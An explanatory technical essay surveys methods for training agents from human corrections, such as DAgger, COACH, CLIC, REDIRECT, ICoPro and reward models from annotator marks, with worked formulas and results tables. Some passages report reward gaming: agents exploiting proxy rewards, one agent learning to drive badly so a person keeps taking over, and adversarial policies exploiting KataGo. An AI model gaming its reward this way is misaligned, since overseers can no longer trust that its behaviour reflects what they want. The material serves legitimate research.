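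Random labelling mistakes may do little lasting harm. In a simulated grid world, both ways of teaching still reached the expert's level with more data when researchers made 30 per cent of the labels random. But people may make consistent errors, such as always underestimating a distance, and more data would not average those out. The same simulations with perfect labels also raise doubts about how much DAgger is needed. DAgger had a clear advantage with a simple linear policy, but none with a more flexible policy, which seldom strayed because it could copy the expert closely.

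DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even when every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues proved this with a robot that makes three left-or-right choices but can only learn "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left first and keeps going left, but if the robot has already gone right, the expert's best option is to go right twice. "Always left" is the better policy, but the first few demonstrations may by chance contain mostly right turns, so that the first policy is "always right". Every run of that policy then receives the labels left, right, right. Since two of every three labels are "right", the next policy is the same. DAgger's bound still holds, because ε is one third, but it guarantees little. A policy that could go left first and right later would avoid the problem.

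*HG-DAgger* (2019) addresses poor labels by giving the person full control of the robot while they correct it. This isn't possible with recorded behaviour, so it makes more sense there to ask people for less precise answers.

### Asking only for more or less

COACH, short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, asks the person only for a direction. For each control, such as steering or braking, the person can say "more", "less" or nothing. In the version by Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, the training label is

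label = a + h × e,

where a is the agent's action, h is 1 for "more" and −1 for "less", and e is a fixed step. Suppose the arm moved left at a speed of 0.2, the person says "more", and e is 0.1. The label is then 0.3.

The original COACH also adjusts how much each piece of advice changes the policy. As *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) explains, a second model learns to predict the person's advice in each state. If the person keeps saying "more" in similar states, the prediction approaches 1 and the policy changes in large steps. If the person alternates between "more" and "less", the prediction stays close to 0 and the policy changes in small steps, since the action is probably nearly right.

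Pérez-Dattari and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks and tested it with ten people, who each practised for about five minutes before teaching a simulated racing car. The researchers gave each key a combination of effects, so that "left" also meant "accelerate less". The cars learned quickly, but not as well as with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. After about 75 minutes with an experienced teacher, the car averaged 903 points, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Most of the reinforcement learning methods listed for comparison scored well below that. The method also taught a small real robot to drive round a track using its camera.

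The teachers gave their advice while the agent was acting, but an annotator could give the same advice about a recording. The direction of a correction is probably easier to judge than its size. However, "more" and "less" only make sense for quantities such as speed or angle, so this wouldn't help when the agent has to choose which button to press.

The researchers also found that the policy learned much faster if it could train repeatedly on stored corrections. A policy with this memory did better with a simulated teacher whose advice was wrong 20 per cent of the time than a policy without it did with a perfect teacher. But stored labels go out of date. If the right speed is 0.6, a correction from 0.2 to 0.3 is an improvement, but once the policy has reached 0.5, training on that old label pulls it back towards 0.3. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues kept only a limited number of recent corrections,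 which reduces the problem but discards some of the person's work.

### Accepting a range of actions

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, proposed a method called CLIC, which treats a correction as evidence that the right action lies somewhere in a region. If the person supplied a replacement action, the region contains every action a that satisfies

distance(a, person's action) ≤ r × distance(agent's action, person's action),

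where r is a number from 0 to 1 called the *radius ratio*.

Suppose the agent chose a speed of 0.2, the person chose 0.6, and r is 0.5. The two actions are 0.4 apart, so the radius is 0.2 and the accepted range runs from 0.4 to 0.8. With r = 0, the range shrinks to exactly 0.6, which is ordinary behavioural cloning. With r = 1, it runs from 0.2, the agent's mistake, to 1.0.

Training moves the policy's choices into this range. Say the policy currently picks 0.2 half the time, 0.45 in 30 per cent of cases and 0.7 in 20 per cent. The training target drops 0.2 and scales up the other two in proportion, to 60 and 40 per cent. CLIC keeps these proportions because the range can also contain poor actions, and the policy's existing preferences reflect what it learned from earlier corrections. (The full method gives the range a soft edge, so that actions just outside it still count a little.)

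Further corrections narrow the range. Suppose the retrained policy chooses 0.75 in the same situation and the person corrects it to 0.65. The distance is only 0.1, so the new range runs from 0.60 to 0.70, well inside the old one. The agent will rarely meet the same situation twice, so the policy network has to apply what it learned to similar situations.

A preference pair would use the same correction less strictly. It would record that 0.6 is better than 0.2 but give the policy no information about 0.4 or 0.9. Methods for agents that also learn from a game's score make such comparisons stricter by requiring the person's action to be rated higher by a margin.

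CLIC can also use advice that gives only a direction. The simplest region then contains every action closer to the improved action than to the agent's own. If the agent chose 0.2 and the improved action is 0.3, the region is everything above 0.25. The advice remains correct after the policy has reached 0.5, so engineers can keep old corrections. When several controls change at once, the method narrows this region to a cone pointing in the advised direction.

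The researchers compared these targets on four simulated robot tasks, such as picking up a can and lifting an object with two arms. As a baseline, they trained a *diffusion policy* on the exact corrections. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes the noise in small steps to produce an action. The table gives the average success rates.

| What the policy learns from each correction | Exact corrections | Noisy corrections | Direction only |
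|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected action itself (diffusion policy) | 96% | 34% | 1.5% |
| A ball around the corrected action (CLIC) | 97% | 93% | 0% |
| A cone in the direction of the correction (CLIC) | 95% | 91% | 93% |

Accepting a region barely reduced performance when the corrections were exact, and helped a great deal when they were not. The 0 per cent in the last column came from choosing a region of the wrong shape. If the person only says "more", the label of 0.3 is barely better than 0.2, and a small ball around 0.3 excludes the right answer of 0.6. The neural-network version of COACH scored 39 per cent with directions only.

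A scripted program played the teacher in these simulations, and the researchers added random noise to its corrections. The noise grew with the size of the agent's mistake, which suits CLIC because its accepted range grows in the same way. Errors in human corrections may not follow this pattern, and they may not be random.

Many current robot policies predict an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions, instead of one action at a time. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such policies by giving each action in the chunk its own accepted range. A diffusion policy doesn't supply the probability of each chunk, so the researchers have the policy generate a chunk and, after every step of noise removal, replace any action outside its range with the person's action. They then train the policy on the finished chunk in the usual way.

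In simulation, this raised average success from 88 to 92 per cent with exact corrections and from 71 to 87 per cent with noisy ones. The gain from noisy corrections is much smaller than in the earlier paper, where the ordinary diffusion policy succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. The earlier policies controlled the robot's speed and the later ones controlled its position, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

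The researchers also had a real robot arm push a T-shaped object into a slot. After 50 demonstrations, neither the ordinary diffusion policy nor the set-supervised one, which accepts a range of actions, succeeded from any of 40 difficult starting positions. A person then corrected the robot over 40 attempts. With those corrections added, the ordinary policy succeeded in 23 of the 40 tests and the set-supervised one in 35.

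Chunks also require longer corrections. The teacher had to stay in control for at least a whole chunk so that every action in it had a human counterpart. An annotator's replacement for step 4 alone would not be enough. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) extends the method to use partly corrected chunks, and also applies accepted ranges to behaviour that nobody corrected.

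### Copying the correction from a good recording

If enough good recordings of a task exist, the annotator may not have to supply the better action or even say where the mistake was. In *REDIRECT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method for robots that have learned a bad habit from flawed demonstrations. For example, a robot might insert a cup correctly and then knock it over when letting go, because some of the people who demonstrated the task did the same. The annotator labels each whole demonstration as good or flawed, and a program locates the mistakes and supplies the better actions.

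1. In each flawed recording, the program lists the moments when the robot starts to move or reverses direction.
2. For each of these moments, it finds four similar moments in different good recordings, by comparing the robot's position and movement and then the camera images.
3. It picks the most typical of the four and measures how far the flawed recording's next actions depart from the good ones. The scale takes into account how much good recordings normally differ from one another.
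4. It places the mistake at the moment where this difference rises most sharply, and calls it the *branch*.
5. Around the branch, it keeps the situations from the flawed recording but replaces the actions with those that followed in one good recording, in their original order.
6. It trains the existing policy on these corrected examples together with the good demonstrations. If an update for the corrected examples would conflict with the good demonstrations, the program removes the conflicting part.

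Suppose the mug goes round the laptop in 100 demonstrations and over it in 30. The program would find the point in each of those 30 where the mug turns towards the laptop, and pair the situations near that point with actions from a similar demonstration where the mug went round the laptop. The policy learns what to do when it is starting to go wrong, which is also the aim of DAgger.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up, pushes or stacks cubes. They trained each policy on 100 good and 30 deliberately flawed demonstrations, then repaired it using 1 per cent as much computation as the original training, measured by the number of examples processed.

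| Treatment | Average success |
|---|---|
| No repair | 68.2% |
| Training away from the flawed actions, without a replacement | 70.2% |
| More training on good demonstrations | 73.7% |
| Replacement actions at a random place in each flawed recording | 81.3% |
| The full method | 90.3% |
| Complete retraining on good demonstrations only | 93.1% |

All the repairs in the table used the same amount of computation. Giving the policy a replacement action helped considerably, while telling it what to avoid made little difference. This gives some support for asking annotators for a replacement action as well as a mark. Finding the right moment also helped, although replacements at a random place achieved more than half of the improvement. The program located the branch within five frames in 74 per cent of the flawed recordings.

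The gains were larger on a real robot arm, where the flawed policies started from much lower success rates. On the cup task, one policy went from 5 successes in 20 attempts to 18, and another from 2 to 17. On the towel-folding task, successes rose from 2 to 15. Repairing the first cup policy took about three minutes of training, compared with nearly four hours for full training. Ordinary training on good demonstrations can also fix these habits if it runs longer. With four times the computation, it brought the second cup policy to 15 successes out of 20.

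The method needs good recordings of the same task, made with the same robot and controls, that pass through similar situations. It can't supply a skill that none of them contains. It also corrects only the largest departure in each recording. When the researchers mixed three kinds of flaw in the stacking task, with different flaws in different recordings, the method raised success from 63 to 81 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for complete retraining. All the flawed recordings were demonstrations that otherwise followed the task closely. An agent's own failures may differ much more from the good recordings, so the search for a similar moment could return a poor match.

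### Corrected steps for language-model agents

Software agents usually choose between separate commands, such as tapping a button or typing some text, so a correction has to name the right command. The data for *Mobile-R1* came from a small model that attempted 1,510 instructions in 28 Chinese phone apps. It produced 4,635 recordings with 24,521 steps, and annotators checked the model's reasoning and commands at each step. This resembles a single round of DAgger, in which people supply the actions for situations the agent reached.

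The engineers first trained the agent to reproduce the annotated steps, as in behavioural cloning, and then used the same steps to score its responses in reinforcement learning. The agent proposed several responses to the same situation, and each earned a point if its command matched the annotators' answer. Training favoured the responses that scored above the average for that situation. A tap counted as correct anywhere inside the right button, which is a natural version of the accepted range and lets people give corrections without judging an exact distance.

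*Mobile-R1* warns that an agent trained only on single steps can become good at predicting the next command but poor at exploring and recovering from mistakes. It therefore adds a last training stage in which the agent carries out whole tasks on a simulated phone. The language model GPT-4o scores each complete attempt on whether the agent finished the task and whether its steps made sense.

Other teams working on the problem that Ross and Bagnell described replace the human expert with a stronger language model. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared the situations that language-model agents reached with those in expert demonstrations, and found that the gap widened as the run went on. It proposes letting the weaker model, called the student, start a task and having the expert model finish it. The student then trains on recordings in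 which the expert continues from the student's mistakes.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original loop. At each turn of a run, either the student or a teacher model acts, and the student learns from the teacher's labels. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved consistently on held-out software-engineering tasks.

A teacher model should avoid much of the difficulty that Laskey's students had, because it reads the run so far and writes the next command in the same way whether or not it chose the earlier ones. Its labels can still be wrong, and if the student acts at that turn, nobody finds out what the teacher's command would have done. If the teacher finishes the task instead, its commands are run, so engineers can check whether the finished program works. Either way, the teacher must be better at the task than the student. For the most capable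 agents, there may be no such model, and people would have to supply the corrections.

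## Correcting game-playing agents that also learn from a score

An agent that only imitates corrections depends on people for everything it learns. A game-playing agent can also practise alone, using reinforcement learning to raise its score, so people only need to correct the mistakes that practice doesn't fix.

Games also suit corrections because a computer can replay a game exactly and the list of possible actions is usually short. An Atari joystick with its fire button allows 18 different inputs, so an annotator can name the right one without estimating a distance, as Laskey's students had to.

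But the score may reward the wrong thing, as it did in CoastRunners. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, trained agents on a reward that gave one point for shooting a fish but did not properly reward rescuing divers or penalize losing a life. Researchers call a reward that only approximates what people want a *proxy reward*. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a small example of how far a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward. One agent earned 23 points of proxy reward and none of the true reward. Another, trained with a penalty for covering things up, earned the same 23 points of proxy reward and 2 points of true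 reward.

Even an accurate score doesn't specify how the agent should play. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pixels to Play* that agents trained on a score can beat the best people, but often in a style unlike a human player's.

### Marking good and bad actions in a strategy game

Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, had people teach a program to fight small battles in the strategy game Wargus. The program controlled five soldiers against five controlled by the game. Every few moments, it chose which other soldier each of its soldiers would attack, and the options included soldiers on its own side. The battles were too fast for people to demonstrate good play or comment live, so they scrolled back and forth through a recording and could mark any available action as good or bad, including actions the program hadn't taken.

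The program then practised by itself, and looked for the policy with the highest value of

λ × (estimated score) − (1 − λ) × (disagreement with the marks).

With λ = 1 the agent learns only from practice, and with λ = 0 only from the marks. It estimates a new policy's score from battles it has already fought. A battle counts double if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce it.

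The disagreement in each marked situation is

−log(1 + P(good) − P(bad)),

where P(good) is the total probability that the policy chooses an action marked good, and P(bad) the same for actions marked bad. Suppose the policy attacks a wounded enemy, which the person marked good, with probability 0.2, and a friend, which the person marked bad, with probability 0.3. The disagreement is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, it falls to −log 1.5, or about −0.41. When the person marks two targets as good, the policy can attack either, because only their total matters. The formula also allows for good actions that the person didn't mention, by treating every unmarked action as equally likely to be good or bad.

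The best λ depends on how good the advice is, which nobody knows beforehand. The program therefore tried 11 values, fought trial battles with each resulting policy, and kept the one that scored best. This protects it against bad advice, but if the score rewarded the wrong thing, the same procedure could throw out good advice.

Judah and colleagues tested the method on marks from four people, the best and worst teacher on each of two maps. The table shows the winning side's remaining hit points, with a minus sign if the program lost.

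| Map and number of marks | Marks only | Marks and 100 practice battles | 100 practice battles only | 500 practice battles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, 33 marks | 160 | 161 | −79 | −7 |
| Map 1, 115 marks | −96 | 93 | −79 | −7 |
| Map 2, 36 marks | 21 | 88 | −34 | 12 |
| Map 2, 91 marks | 64 | 119 | −34 | 12 |

A few dozen marks helped more than hundreds of practice battles. The number of marks poorly predicted how much they helped, and the person who gave 33 on the first map taught far better than the one who gave 115. The weaker teacher's program lost badly when it learned from the marks alone, but it recovered when it also learned from practice.

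The live study was less favourable to practice. Ten people each taught one program that learned only from marks, for 30 minutes, and one that also practised, for 60 minutes. Nine of them got the first program to win with at least 50 hit points left, but only six did so with the second. With so few people the difference may be chance, but Judah and colleagues suggest some likely causes. People had to wait three to seven minutes during each practice session, and most gave the practising program only about half as much advice. After practice, it sometimes played badly and seemed to ignore their advice, which frustrated them. Letting people leave during practice would remove the wait, but the program could still seem to ignore their advice afterwards.

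### How ICoPro combines corrections with a score

Jiang and colleagues developed a method called ICoPro (Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards). The agent learns a Q-value for each action and chooses the action with the highest Q-value. The annotator sees a short segment of play and can replace one action, or accept the segment if every action was good. In Atari games, a segment has 25 steps, less than two seconds of play. Each round of training has three phases.

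1. *Collect.* The agent plays, usually for 5,000 steps, and the annotator reviews a random sample of segments.
2. *Fine-tune.* The agent trains only on the corrections gathered so far, until it ranks the annotator's action first in 98 per cent of the corrected situations.
3. *Propagate.* The agent trains on the corrections and the proxy reward together, so that the effect of each correction spreads to other situations.

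In the largest experiment on the game Boxing, the agent played 100 rounds and received 20 corrections in each. This came to 2,000 corrections for 500,000 steps, or 0.4 per cent. The annotator saw only a tenth of the play.

The fine-tuning phase uses a *margin loss*, which is high when the annotator's action doesn't have a clear lead over the others. For a corrected situation s it is

loss = max over all actions a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, annotator's action),

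where m(a) is 0 for the annotator's action and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the agent fired, with a Q-value of 0.50, and the annotator says it should have moved up, which has a Q-value of 0.48. The loss is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.48 = 0.07. A third action with a Q-value of 0.30 makes no difference, because it isn't the closest rival. If training changes the first two values to 0.46 for firing and 0.52 for moving up, the loss is zero, since moving up now leads by more than 0.05. Without the margin, the network could bring the loss to zero by giving every action the same value.

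The margin loss affects only the order of the actions and the gap between them. The agent has to learn from the reward whether moving up is worth half a point or fifty.

### Spreading a correction to other situations

The propagation phase adds two standard losses from reinforcement learning. The first compares the Q-value of the action the agent took with

target = reward + 0.99 × (highest Q-value in the next situation),

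and squares the difference. If the agent earns nothing at this step, but the best action in the next situation has a Q-value of 0.60, the target is 0.594. With a current estimate of 0.40, the loss is 0.194², or about 0.04. When a correction raises the best value in one situation, training therefore also raises the value of the action that led there, then of the action before that, and so on.

Passing changes back one step at a time is slow. The second loss adds up the rewards from several steps (20 in most of the games) before using a Q-value, so a change can travel back that many steps at once. This estimate is rougher because the rewards came from what the agent did, including its mistakes, and a better policy might have earned more.

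Neither loss can directly measure how good the annotator's action was, because the agent fired and the recording doesn't show what would have happened if it had moved up. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep the margin loss on the corrections during this phase so that the agent doesn't forget them. If the agent moves up in a similar situation in a later round, the reward will provide evidence about whether the advice was good.

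More than 99 per cent of the steps have no correction at all. For these, ICoPro invents labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the Q-value network, updated only once or twice per round, and treats the copy's highest-ranked action as if an annotator had chosen it. If the copy gives firing 0.52 and moving up 0.50, the *pseudo-label* is "fire", and the margin loss pushes the value of firing at least 0.05 above the rest. The total loss is

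one-step reward loss + several-step reward loss + ½ × margin loss on corrections + ½ × margin loss on pseudo-labels.

Pseudo-labels extend what the agent learned from the corrections to situations that nobody reviewed and stop its behaviour from changing too abruptly. But if the frozen copy ranks a bad action first, the pseudo-labels reinforce the mistake until the reward or another correction outweighs them.

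### What the corrections added

Jiang and colleagues compared ICoPro with agents that played the same amount but learned from only one source. Programs supplied the corrections in place of a human annotator. The table gives average game scores from the runs with the larger number of corrections tested for each game. "Imitation during training" adapts *HG-DAgger* to recorded corrections and skips the propagation phase. "Imitation afterwards" trains once on all the corrections ICoPro had collected.

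| Game and number of corrections | Reward only | Imitation afterwards | Imitation during training | ICoPro | Simulated annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, 2,000 | 2.0 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Seaquest, 8,000 | 707 | 758 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Ms Pac-Man, 8,000 | 1,774 | 2,877 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |
| Hero, 16,000 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

ICoPro did better than either source alone in all four games. It needed few corrections in simpler games. In Pong, it matched its annotator after 375 corrections, while an earlier method, ActionImitation, had used 10,000.

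In the Atari results, the comparison with the "reward only" column mostly measures how much practice the corrections save, because the simulated annotators had learned from the same reward, by the same method, but for longer. The Boxing annotator had practised for 10 million steps, compared with 500,000 for the agents in the table. The results can't show that corrections fix a faulty score, because the annotators had never learned anything that the score didn't reward.

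A driving simulation tested this better. Jiang and colleagues trained the annotator on a detailed reward for speed, lane changes and avoiding crashes, then gave each agent one of five rewards. Some were much cruder, including one that only penalised crashes. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro came close to the annotator's driving under all five rewards, while agents that learned from the reward alone gave unstable results and often ended up driving worse.

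In Hero, where the player rescues trapped miners, ICoPro fell clearly short of its annotator even with 16,000 corrections. With 8,000, it averaged 17,863, which is lower than practice without corrections achieved. Jiang and colleagues point to the game's 18 actions and long episodes. The reward was also crude, because agents received one point for either rescuing a miner or shooting a creature, while the game awards 1,000 points for a miner and 50 for a creature. But the annotator had learned from the same reward, so the reward can't fully explain the gap.

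Removing parts of ICoPro shows that fine-tuning and pseudo-labels depend on each other.

| Version | Boxing | Hero |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fine-tuning nor pseudo-labels | 41.7 | 17,814 |
| Fine-tuning only | 48.2 | 17,805 |
| Pseudo-labels only | 51.8 | 8,398 |
| Both | 61.5 | 23,344 |

In Hero, pseudo-labels without fine-tuning cut the score by more than half, probably because the frozen copy had not yet learned the latest corrections, so its pseudo-labels taught the agent to repeat its old mistakes. After fine-tuning, the same technique raised the score by about 5,500 points. Small differences in this table mean little, because each version with one part missing was trained only three times, and the Boxing result for pseudo-labels alone varied widely between runs.

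### Setting the values to +1 and −1

Peng and colleagues had already proposed another way to put corrections into Q-values. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), a person watches the agent live and takes control when it does something wrong. Training then pushes the Q-value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the agent's intended action towards −1:

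loss = (Q(s, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)².

With the earlier values of 0.48 and 0.50, the loss is 0.27 + 2.25 = 2.52. The margin loss was only 0.07, because a small change in the values would put them in the right order, while this loss pushes each value toward a specific number.

The method uses no score. It applies the one-step target above with every reward set to zero, which spreads the values to situations where nobody took control. An action that leads directly to a situation worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and an action ten steps earlier gets about 0.90.

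Peng and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to simply give the person's actions a reward of +1 and the agent's rejected actions a reward of −1. The environment never carries out a rejected action, so there is no next situation from which to calculate its target. That leaves only the +1 for the person's actions, and the agent can collect more of it by driving badly enough that the person keeps taking over. In a preliminary experiment, agents trained this way learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

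An agent trained with fixed values instead of rewards learned to drive a route in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes. The person supplied 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. An agent trained on a score needed 300,000 steps to do about as well. In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, agents trained with fixed values reached their destination in 86 per cent of tests, compared with 22 per cent when the values weren't spread to other situations. The rate with HG-DAgger was 5 per cent, although Peng and colleagues ran it only once.

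The method did much worse when Jiang and colleagues adapted it to recorded Atari play. In Boxing it scored 7.8 without the game's reward and 13.4 with it, against 61.5 for ICoPro. They argue that the method's fixed target values clash with the reward. Suppose the agent can expect about five more points from either of two actions, with Q-values of 5.00 and 4.98, and the human prefers the second. ICoPro's margin loss only has to reverse their order. The adapted method pulls the values towards −1 and +1, while the reward loss pulls them back towards 5.

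This can't explain the result without the reward, because nothing pulls the values back in that case. The shortage of corrections probably matters more there. In the traffic simulator, the person controlled 37 per cent of the steps, while the Boxing annotator corrected 0.4 per cent. The person in the simulator also watched everything, so not intervening was a sign of approval, whereas nobody saw most of the Boxing play. The comparison is good evidence for the margin loss when corrections are rare, but weak evidence about which method is better for live takeovers.

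### How much the results depend on an ideal annotator

The simulated annotators had an advantage that people lack. For every step in a segment, the program calculated

gap = Q(its own choice) − Q(the agent's action),

using its own Q-values, and corrected the step with the largest gap. If the gap was 0.02 at step 8 and 0.30 at step 15, it corrected step 15. People can only estimate such gaps.

Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of annotator error. First, they replaced some of the corrections with random actions in Boxing, Seaquest and the driving simulation. The agents still did well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random, and they clearly outperformed the annotators when half were random. The reward helps because it provides independent evidence against random errors. But the program still chose the most important step to correct, so this test only covers an annotator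 who knows where the mistake was and names the wrong action.

The second test used weaker programs as annotators, which could be wrong about both the step and the action. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent corrected by an annotator that scored about −15 still scored above 10. But more corrections from a poor annotator sometimes made the agent worse, because a weak player's mistakes are consistent and don't average out.

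Real people gave fewer than 500 corrections in each of three environments. They read instructions and watched an example video, but didn't have to play first. While reviewing a segment, they could see what happened before and after each step, so if a lane change in the driving task ended in a crash, they could choose the other lane. The table compares ICoPro with imitation of the same human corrections.

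| Environment | Measure | Imitation only | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Average speed, on a scale from 19 to 30 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| Driving | Runs that ended in a crash | 41% | 22% |
| Pong | Average score | −11.3 | 7.8 |
| Seaquest | Divers rescued | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Seaquest provides the best evidence that people can teach an agent what the score leaves out. The simulated annotator rescued only 1.9 divers on average after 4.6 million steps of practice, while the agent with human corrections rescued 3.2 after 100,000. In the driving task, the only reward was a penalty for crashing, and Jiang and colleagues never got such fast driving from that reward alone. But the instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing, and the corrected agent crashed in more than a fifth of runs, so it only partly succeeded.

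The study doesn't report how many people gave corrections or how often they would have agreed with each other. It also doesn't compare the steps people chose with those the program chose, for example by having both correct the same segments. So we know that ICoPro can work with human corrections, but not how much worse it performs when people choose the wrong step.

### Repairing the score instead

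ICoPro leaves the faulty score unchanged, so in every later round the reward losses push the agent back towards shooting fish, and the corrections have to counteract them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) changes the score itself. People compare pairs of trajectories, and training adjusts a correction term added to the proxy reward until the total ranks the pairs as they did. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method keeps the added term close to zero.

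Suppose the proxy gives 50 points to a boat that circles for bonuses and 40 to one that finishes the race, but the person prefers the one that finishes. Training could correct the ranking by adding more than 10 points to finishing or taking more than 10 from circling. The method favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory, on the assumption that a faulty score is usually too high.

A repaired score affects everything the agent learns afterwards, including in situations the person never saw. But the agent may need a lot of practice to find actions that score well under it. Corrections provide such actions immediately, so the two approaches could work well together.

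### Testing a suggested move in Go

In Go, winning is the whole aim, so engineers can rely on the score to check a correction. KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing against itself, does this. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* explains that some of its practice games start from positions taken from human games and other outside sources, and that some of these positions come with a "hint", an unexpected move that may be good. The program must examine that move more deeply, but it learns from the games that follow instead of copying the hint, so it can also learn that the move is bad. ICoPro, by contrast, raises the value of a correction before the agent has tried it.

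A position without a hint works more like a bare mark. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a separate project on a difficult Go problem. KataGo received positions from human attempts at a solution, but not the moves that people believed were best, so it had to find good moves by playing from those positions.

Users also report individual mistakes. On a Go forum, the user sunshower posted a position in which KataGo recommended a losing move even after more than 500,000 steps of search. Sunshower hoped that KataGo's developer would add the position to training. KataGo's *Extra Networks* reports that work on such blind spots was still under way in 2025.

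The developer warned that the networks given this extra training on outside positions might be slightly weaker against KataGo itself, perhaps because they had to learn more kinds of position. Fixing known mistakes also doesn't guarantee that there are no others. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an opponent that exploits a different weakness from the cyclic attacks already known. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24 and later fell into the opponent's trap. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

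### Agents in game development

Game studios could use correctable agents to test their games. Yue and colleagues suggest telling an agent in words to explore hidden areas or stress-test a game's collision system. They also describe an assistant that plays the repetitive parts of a game and lets the player step in. However, their agent learned from demonstrations and ordinary gameplay videos, not from corrections. Adding a score would take a lot of work because engineers have to connect a program to each game separately, so people would have to supply more of the feedback.

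In much of the recent work on game development, feedback from play changes the game rather than the agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a system in which one agent played ten browser games and another revised them to give players more chance to improve. After three revisions, the first agent's improvement between early and late attempts had risen from 12.4 to 34.3 points at the highest skill setting. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), agents' reports were almost as useful as human testers' reports for revising games that suited the agents. People still had to judge whether a game was frustrating or boring.

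The RSIGame system comes closer to correcting the game-playing agent. *Comparing Experiences of Speech-Driven Game Modification* (2026) reports that when progress stalls, a person can play the game and write the policy for the next stage. But RSIGame's researchers did not set out to measure the effect of the human contribution.

The agents in this newer work also start with far more knowledge than the Atari agents, which learned each game from scratch. According to *PlayCraft* (2026), agents built on models such as GPT-6 can work out a game's rules from screenshots and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. These agents may need far fewer than 2,000 corrections, and a person could explain a mistake to them in words. If a game has no usable score, engineers can build a reward from people's judgements, as DeepMind did for agents in a simulated 3D playhouse.

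## Turning marks of progress and error into a reward

A mark of progress or error alone gives the agent no better action to imitate, but engineers can train a reward model on these marks and then use reinforcement learning to find one.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team did this on a large scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its agents had 71 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but later work on robots uses many of the same ideas. In a simulated 3D playhouse, one player gave instructions or asked questions in everyday language, and a second player carried out the instructions or answered the questions. The team first trained an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of two people playing together. People then gave instructions to this agent in five-minute episodes. In some episodes, another person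 watched and took control when the agent was failing.

Annotators reviewed the recordings afterwards. The video showed the playhouse from the agent's viewpoint alongside the dialogue, and annotators could move back and forth through it and mark any moment as positive or negative. A moment was positive if the agent completed an instruction or came closer to doing so, and negative if it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and putting the duck on the shelf were each marked as positive. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over was marked as negative. Annotators also marked what the agent said, and a relevant question about which ball the person meant counted as progress.

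Annotators made 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes (roughly 30,000 hours of play), or about 14 marks per episode. Most episodes had only one annotator, so differences in judgement between annotators could average out only across many episodes.

### How the reward model learns from a mark

The reward model gives every moment a score, called its *utility* (U), based on the images and dialogue up to that point. It learns these scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which normally compares two separate recordings. Here the two things compared are an earlier and a later moment in the same episode, so the team called its version the *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model*. If every mark between the two moments is positive, the annotator presumably prefers the later one, and the loss is

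loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(U(earlier) − U(later))) ).

If every mark between them is negative, the two utilities change places.

Suppose the utility is 0.2 before the agent picks up the duck and 1.0 afterwards, with a positive mark in between. The model then gives the annotator's preference a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the mark were negative, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training reduces the loss by moving the two utilities further apart if their order matches the mark, or by reversing their order if it doesn't.

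The main formula printed in the paper differs from the standard form given above. For a positive mark, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the *earlier* moment is better, without a minus sign in front. Minimising this also raises the later moment's score relative to the earlier one's, but the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. It is −1.17 for a gap of 0.8 and about −8 for a gap of 8, so training would keep pushing apart moments that were already in the right order. Anyone who mistook the formula for a likelihood and maximised it would train the model to score the earlier moment higher. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses the standard form, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

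Pairs of moments with no mark between them have a different loss, C × (U(later) − U(earlier))², where C is a fixed weight. This penalizes changes in utility where nothing notable happened. The loss excludes pairs that have both positive and negative marks between them.

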